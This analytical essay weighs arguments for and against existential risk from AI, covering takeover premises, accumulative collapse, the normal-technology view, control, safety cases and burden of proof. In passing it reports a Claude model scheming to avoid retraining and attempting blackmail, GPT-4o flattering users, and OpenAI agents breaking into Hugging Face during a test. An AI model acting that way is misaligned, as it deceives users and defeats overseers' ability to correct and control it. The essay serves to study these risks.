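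They also disagree about how people would respond to a warning. Bentham's Bulldog expects that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough for a ban, and he cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms points out that many countries kept their reactors and that some are building new ones. He thinks governments would be more likely to move the research into state projects and race one another. For a warning to save us, he argues, the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite against it, they must win, and the ban must last. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. Harms takes the 80% from Bentham's Bulldog, but he is now doing what he objected to, which is using a chain of moderate probabilities to make an outcome look unlikely. His list is still useful because it shows what someone who says 60%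 has to believe.

### How much less a substantial probability has to prove

In 2024 Dung, the philosopher who proposed the lower and upper bounds, argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His conclusion is worded almost as strongly as the book's title, but he invites readers to give each premise a probability and to treat the product as the minimum probability of the conclusion. His five premises follow.

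1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to, somebody will.
3. If somebody does, at least one such system will be misaligned, meaning that it doesn't try to do what its designers want.
4. If so, at least one misaligned system will try to disempower humanity.
5. If one tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This definition makes the fifth premise almost automatically true, except when an attempt begins before 2100 and succeeds later, so the difficulty now lies in the first premise. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power and asks whether people would then be disempowered. A reader has to answer the same question before judging how likely Dung's first premise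 is.

If the fifth premise is granted, someone who thinks each of the other four is slightly more likely to be false than true, at 47% each, should still put the risk at about 5%. At 56% each, the risk is 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares need nearly 99% for each of their steps to reach 95% overall, so a single serious doubt defeats their claim to near-certainty but only slightly weakens a claim of 5%. If Bentham's Bulldog is right that machines have a 20% chance of being unable to win, a 5% estimate that had ignored this falls only to 4%.

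The number of builders supports Dung's third premise. If 20 groups each had a 90% chance of aligning their system, the chance that at least one would fail would be 88%, provided the failures were independent. They might not be, since one good method could protect everyone who used it. An aligned system might also stop the others. Dung accepts this possibility but thinks it requires too much luck: alignment would have to be fairly easy, its lessons would have to carry over to dangerous systems, the first builder would have to be responsible, and its system would have to be able to stop everyone else's.

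Dung's definition of misalignment causes more trouble, because it makes the third premise easy to accept but the fourth harder. A chatbot that flatters its users when its designers want honesty counts as misaligned, yet it may not aim to rule anyone. Dung defends the fourth premise by arguing that power helps with almost any goal. He concedes that machines, like people, may have a mixture of motives that weakens this argument, but replies that a system with mixed motives could still be unfriendly. He adds that current training seems to give a system one final goal, the reward it learns to maximise.

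This last point conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They expect trouble because a system rewarded for painting barns needn't end up caring about barns or about the reward, whereas Dung expects it because the reward does become the goal. Either kind of system might be dangerous, but no system can be both, so a reader shouldn't treat the two arguments as reinforcing each other.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

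Yudkowsky, Soares and Dung all describe machines that take power. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis doesn't require such a machine. In it, many small disruptions end in an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's illustrative story, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who trust no source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

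One objection is that humanity has survived past collapses of civilizations and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more connected, and cites Covid's disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. This connection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and supply chains did recover after Covid. Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which the scenario supports better because the damage wouldn't have to be permanent.

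Kasirzadeh's hypothesis doesn't add support to the book's thesis that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Fake videos and lost jobs are about as likely whether or not that thesis is true, so their likelihood ratio for it is close to 1. The hypothesis does support the broader claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, because it adds another way that could happen. Suppose someone gives a takeover a 5% chance and an irreversible collapse a 4% chance, including a 1% chance of both. Their estimate of existential catastrophe from AI is then 5% + 4% − 1%, or 8%, but their estimate of a takeover is still 5%.

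Like Nielsen's doomsday cult, this route doesn't depend on machines having lasting goals, so refuting that assumption wouldn't lower the 4%. But a collapse could make a takeover more or less likely. Weakened institutions would be worse at resisting one, while a collapse that closed the chip factories might prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a slow change without a collapse. People might hand over one decision after another to AI for good reasons, gradually weakening the institutions that let them object or change course. The paper doesn't claim that dependence on AI must end this way. Someone who includes this outcome in her estimate of the risk has to say so.

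### What recent AI systems contribute

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes very capable AI more plausible. According to *On AI Doom*, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release because its hacking skills could do so much damage, and gave it to security firms and banks so they could fix their software. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction written independently of the book, notes that the leading companies openly aim for AI that can do anything a person can. These facts bear mainly on whether somebody will build a superintelligence, the condition in the book's title.

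They also support part of a story that Yudkowsky told on the Lex Fridman podcast. Truong and colleagues found two factual premises in it: companies train AI on computers with an internet connection, and security systems have human and technical weaknesses that a clever enough AI could exploit. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the second hard to doubt. But a break-in is little evidence for the causal premise the story also needs, that an AI which reached a less closely watched computer could improve itself unseen until it was able to kill everyone.

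There is also evidence that training produces behaviour nobody wanted. Harms mentions OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering users after training on human approval, and the antisocial remarks of xAI's Grok. A complete case also has to include the contrary evidence. Harms calls Anthropic's Claude "shockingly good at behaving in nice ways" and grants that confusion easily explains its attempts at blackmail. In an earlier experiment, a Claude model schemed to avoid retraining, but one of Harms's critics points out that later versions haven't repeated this.

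None of this evidence bears on the second step of the book's argument, that a far more capable system would satisfy its drives in ways that leave no room for people. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if ordinary training led to this outcome, today's models would already consider a takeover in their written reasoning, and he says they never have. Harms doesn't expect such thoughts yet, because training doesn't reward them and current models have too little situational awareness. If he is right, the absence of such thoughts so far is weak evidence about the goals of stronger models.

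Harms makes predictions that researchers could check. He expects models to try to gain resources and avoid shutdown in small ways first. He expects a model's first thoughts of taking over to sound kind, such as a plan to reach more people so that it can help all of humanity. Researchers could decide now what would count as such a thought, and then look for it in models that understand their situation better. Finding it regularly would count against Bentham's Bulldog, and a long search that found nothing would count against Harms, unless the models had learned to keep such thoughts out of what they write.

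## What a case for low risk has to establish

Suppose a critic found a fatal flaw in every argument for high risk. A listener whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen from 5% to 17% because of those arguments should return to 5%. She shouldn't drop to 0.1%, because a failed argument for danger isn't evidence of safety. To get that low, she needs evidence that is about 53 times as likely if AI will not cause a catastrophe as if it will.

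Sceptics sometimes find the arguments for doom weak and conclude that the risk is tiny, which follows only if they had good reason to think it tiny before considering those arguments. Nielsen thinks that many people dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible, although a doomsday cult could still misuse an obedient AI. If a long search for a sound argument for doom finds none, that is some evidence that none exists, but the two sides disagree about whether the search has found one.

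A case for low risk has to meet the same requirements as a case for high risk, such as naming an outcome and a date. It also has to show that every route to catastrophe is unlikely, because one likely route is enough to make the risk high.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's grounds for calm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer positive grounds for thinking the risk is low in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that greater capability won't give AI power unless people hand it over.

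They also doubt that greater capability will be as useful as many people expect. They think a person working with AI can match AI working alone at most things, except where speed is decisive, as in chess. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is harder to test than it first appears. An experiment in which a chatbot talks people into giving money to charity wouldn't refute it, because people often give to charity anyway.

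In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts a different part of the case for high risk, the claim that AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed us. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A concerned reader can reply that the doublings continued because the number of researchers grew, and that AI could multiply research effort much faster than universities can. Thorstad's argument is strongest where research has to wait for something that extra researchers can't speed up, such as a slow experiment or a new factory.

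Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence concerns slow diffusion, the long time that people and organisations take to make real use of a technology. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

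Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt because institutions have done so before. Competition made American meatpacking, steamboats and mines dangerous until regulation made companies bear the cost of their accidents. Waymo has been cautious in developing self-driving cars and has outlasted more reckless rivals. They also give social media as a counterexample. Companies neglected the harm their products might do, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

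Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the paperclip machine relies on correction through experience. A robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They accept that a system could behave well only until it had enough power, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard this as an engineering problem, because defenders can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to look for deception.

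Sceptics can add the record of failed predictions of doom, although that record is short and could not have included a prediction that came true. Failed predictions about smaller effects are more informative. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that the widely predicted wave of AI manipulation in elections has not arrived. It also discusses a 2021 forecast of 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading voice among those concerned about AI risk. The forecast was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he has acknowledged, mostly wrong about its effects on society. This is mild evidence that people who understand AI well can still overestimate how quickly it will disrupt the world.

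| Ground for low risk | What it depends on | What has happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what capability can achieve | People with AI keep up with AI alone | AI systems improve parts of their own machinery, under human direction |
| Slow diffusion | Serious harm requires wide use | Economic figures look ordinary, but OpenAI's agents did harm during a test |
| Institutions that adapt | Damage is visible and comes early | The American government has done little to prepare |
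| Correction through experience | Early failures are small and resemble later ones | People caught the agents that hacked into Hugging Face, but only after they had got in |
| Failed predictions of doom | AI resembles earlier technologies | Another year without a catastrophe, which adds little |

The middle three grounds all assume that people will have time to notice trouble and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that the parts of their position support one another, so they think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. A reader who thinks the risk would be substantial in that case needs high confidence in the whole position to reach a low estimate. Suppose she is 80% sure that their general picture is right, and puts the risk at 0.5% if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. Her overall estimate is 4.4%. More evidence that institutions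 adapt when change is gradual could at most reduce the 0.5% to zero, which would leave her estimate at 4%. Even then, she would have to be more than 95% sure of the general picture to get below 1%.

The essay also leaves out some of what a complete case for low risk needs. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI. They describe what they consider the median outcome but give no probabilities, so a reader could agree that it is the median and still put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They also say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen computers. That is reasonable, but it means their essay alone can't support a low estimate for the whole century.

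### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes a very different future in which AI takes over the work of AI research, progress accelerates sharply and superintelligence soon follows. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote it with others. Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where he disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits govern its progress, and that people can control it without aligning it.

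Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had misunderstood their disagreement with him. He thought it mattered greatly whether AI systems could improve themselves, and was surprised that their essay barely mentioned this. They had said little about it because they think the main obstacles are outside the systems, in regulations, habits and the need for real-world trials, and that better technical design can't remove them. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems do improve themselves.

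Members of both teams later wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if somebody builds and deploys such systems within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. Neither team expected this before 2029. The three members of the *AI 2027* team who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

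The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of the signatories spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Ordinary news therefore does little to show which side is right. Thompson, a journalist who admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, noted in 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even radiologists were seeing more jobs and higher pay. These figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now. But both teams expected a fairly normal economy at this stage, so the figures are about as likely under one view as under the other.

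Spectacular new models don't settle much either, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow change doesn't depend on capabilities stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view, and not to become less sympathetic after the next breakthrough. The most relevant evidence would be how quickly organisations entrust important work to AI and whether automated research keeps running into outside obstacles. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could disagree about what counts as "fairly general".

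In the joint statement, both teams also accept that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect. So Narayanan and Kapoor can't rely on ordinary training to make systems safe, as Bentham's Bulldog does when he gives it a 70% chance of working. They rely on control, which means limiting what a system can do even if it has bad aims. The *AI 2027* team agrees that control works for weaker systems but expects it to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The two teams' estimates of the risk probably depend more on this disagreement about control than on anything about the economy.

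### What 2026 did to the argument

Slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because a criminal can start using a new tool immediately even if a hospital takes years to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Thompson. Their argument about misuse relies instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

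Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. People responded with better software, faster repairs and payments to those who reported flaws. Programs that find flaws far faster than people can became free to everyone, and they ended up helping defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders more eventually too, though they think it may give attackers the advantage for a while and put hospitals, schools and power grids at serious risk.

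This precedent is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can repair human bodies as quickly as software. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the steps between having information and having a weapon, such as buying materials and learning laboratory skills, and want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would help, but only if it is in place before an attack. They also admit that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, even on measures that both sides support. So in 2026 they were arguing that institutions could build resilience with enough effort, but a case for low risk has to establish that institutions will do so.

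Kapoor and Narayanan also hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that the speed of development therefore matters less. The break-in at Hugging Face weakens this reason for worrying less about what happens inside the laboratory, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Regulators who watched only how hospitals and banks used AI would have missed it. The incident does support Kapoor and Narayanan's belief in layers of defence outside the model, since Hugging Face's staff and software detected the intruders.

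Thompson disagrees with the policy conclusions of *AI as Normal Technology*, but a sceptic about the paper need not. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that those conclusions may be right and that AI's effects may be gradual at first. It objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because effects that are gradual at first can later become abrupt.

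### What a clean record can show

Sceptics often point out that AI has killed few people so far, and developers point to tests that their models have passed. A simple calculation shows how much a clean record is worth. If each run of a system has a probability p of going badly wrong, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with that record is the rate at which n trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. This rate, the 95% upper bound, is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

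After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The true rate may be zero. But a system that failed 0.3% of the time would still pass all 1,000 runs about one time in 20, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million clean runs. That many realistic tests are easy to arrange for a chatbot that might insult a customer, but much harder for a system that might help to build a weapon.

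The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use. If the 1,000 runs are slight variations on ten situations, the evidence is worth closer to ten runs, for which the bound is about 26%. If the developer then releases a new version, the earlier results apply only to the extent that the two versions are alike. Attackers also don't choose requests at random. A flaw that affects one request in a million is rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly.

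Narayanan and Kapoor describe two cases in which conditions changed. The developers of the early Bing chatbot evidently didn't expect conversations to last more than a few exchanges, and it began to behave bizarrely in longer ones. Any number of short, polite conversations would have given little evidence of this. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after suspecting an infection.

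The same problem affects the record of AI as a whole. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe today's technology, and people are worried about what comes later. Even for today's technology, the record is short, and four years without a catastrophe only put an upper bound of about 53% on the yearly rate. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but people rule it out for reasons other than the four-year record.

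### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries often have to argue that a system is safe when nobody can test it enough times to be sure. One way is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a safety case for an AI model, a developer could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try.

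Weakness is the easiest of these to support, since a developer can give the model dangerous tasks and show that it fails. But the argument stops working as models improve. After its agents broke into another company during a test in July 2026, OpenAI could hardly claim that they were unable to do so. A developer in that position has to argue that safeguards will hold or that the model has no harmful aims, and both are harder to test. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, so the break-in doesn't show that those safeguards would have failed, but it does show that a safety case has to cover how the developer tests a model as well as the product itself.

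Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as an estimate of risk. A safety case argues that a system is safe, without trying to list every way things could go wrong or how likely and severe each would be. They add that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do, which is a source of danger rather than the danger itself. Estimating the danger also requires knowing who would use the ability, against whom, and what would stand in their way.

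Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other events. A bridge designer can offer such a guarantee by calculating the load each beam will carry. AI developers can't yet do so, because training produces a network whose workings they don't fully understand. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into systems that people can verify.

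Even a sound safety case covers only one system. If 200 systems each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe despite their safety cases, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. A case for low risk needs much smaller figures, or some reason to think that one failure wouldn't be fatal.

### Who has to prove what

Each side would like the other to carry the burden of proof. Sceptics say that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and Thorstad uses this principle against the idea of runaway self-improvement. The principle is correct, because an extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior probability. But it can't settle which claim is extraordinary, and the two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed about that.

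Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's survival stories put the burden of argument on optimists. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks this usefully forces anyone confident of survival to state their assumptions about AI systems and the institutions that must cope with them. But the method alone can't show that survival is improbable, because someone who gives good reasons for a 99.99% chance of survival has met the burden.

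Vredenburgh also thinks a case for low risk has to establish more than Cappelen and colleagues suppose. In their model, a technical plateau is enough to save humanity, but she replies that it may not prevent the accumulating kind of disaster that Kasirzadeh describes, which ordinary systems could cause. She compares this danger to the financial system before a crisis. Banks ran down their cash reserves for years and could still borrow from one another when they ran short, so nothing forced regulators to act until one shock exposed them all. She suggests stress tests like those that central banks now run, instead of waiting for a warning accident. An optimist who relies on a plateau therefore needs a separate answer to this danger.

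*Big Bang, Low Bar* assigns the burden of proof according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms treat many patients with harmless chest pain as possible heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. The paper argues that wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be the worst mistake of all, so those who want to set it aside need an exceptionally strong case. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the burden falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, because a government shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

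Both arguments concern what to do, and neither is evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor blur the distinction when they list reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and omit reasons they might underestimate it, on the grounds that the other side has the burden of proof. That may be fair in a debate about a law, but estimating the probability requires looking for errors in both directions.

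### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object more fundamentally that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. Forecasters also cannot calculate its probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, because nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. Forecasters therefore have only their own judgement to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if two academics announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for evidence and not simply adopt the figure.

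Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether their estimates of rare dangers are reliable, because exaggerating them hardly lowers the forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such exaggeration is undetectable in practice.

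The hundred million figure applies only if the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, about a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1% would usually be enough. Similarly, by the rule of three, someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent disasters, none of which happens, has probably set her probabilities too high. The more serious difficulty is that no forecaster has a long record on rare disasters, and skill at forecasting floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

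One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is also a judgement about probabilities with no reference class to support it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends numerical forecasts because they let people check who has been right about AI progress, which is harder with words such as "serious risk". Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Had she not given the number, listeners might have thought that she agreed with them.

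Narayanan and Kapoor show that no expensive decision should depend on whether the risk is 3% or 6%, but that doesn't establish that governments can do without probabilities. A government that ignores a danger is treating it as small.

### How low is low enough

How much the risk estimate matters depends on the drawbacks of acting. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the measure would save 800,000 of today's eight billion people on average, so even a firm sceptic should accept it if its drawbacks are small. Now suppose a drastic measure would halve the risk but delay medical progress enough to cause 20 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.5%. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 20% and 0.12%, so they would reasonably disagree about this measure.

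One sceptical forecaster in that project called even a 1% risk too high, and by the standards of other industries it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle flights, while engineers estimated the real rate at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. If we held AI to aviation's standard, showing that the risk was below 1% would do little to show that it was acceptable, and even one in 10,000 would be a thousand times too high. But people accept greater risks when refusing them is also dangerous, as patients do when they choose surgery, so we can't simply apply aviation's standard to AI.

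Adding future generations usually strengthens the argument for precaution, but Thorstad points out a complication in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century has the same value v and humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in each. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If every century has the same value and carries the same 20% risk of extinction, the expected value of the future is that of four centuries. Removing a fraction of this century's risk adds only that fraction of one century's value, however high the risk is, so removing all of it adds the value of one century. The gain is limited because people who survived this century would still face the same danger in the next. A pessimist who thinks the risk will stay high forever therefore has less to gain from reducing it now than she might expect. The gain is much larger if this century is unusually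 dangerous and later ones will be safe, but she would have to argue for that separately. This limit hardly matters to someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today.

Vredenburgh also asks which decision the probability should apply to. Releasing one slightly better model might add a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, which looks small beside its benefits. Five hundred such releases would add nearly 5%. A regulator who judges each release separately could approve them all, while one who judges the whole programme might stop it, even if both accept the same figures. She doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have handled climate change.

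Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid much of this by choosing policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. Their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team lists several, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and keeping AI away from the control of critical systems. Whether to make powerful models freely available is a harder question. Doing so would help many defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but it could also put an uncontrollable system in everyone's hands. Restricting them would have the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that compromise is unlikely to work here, so a government has to decide which danger it considers greater.
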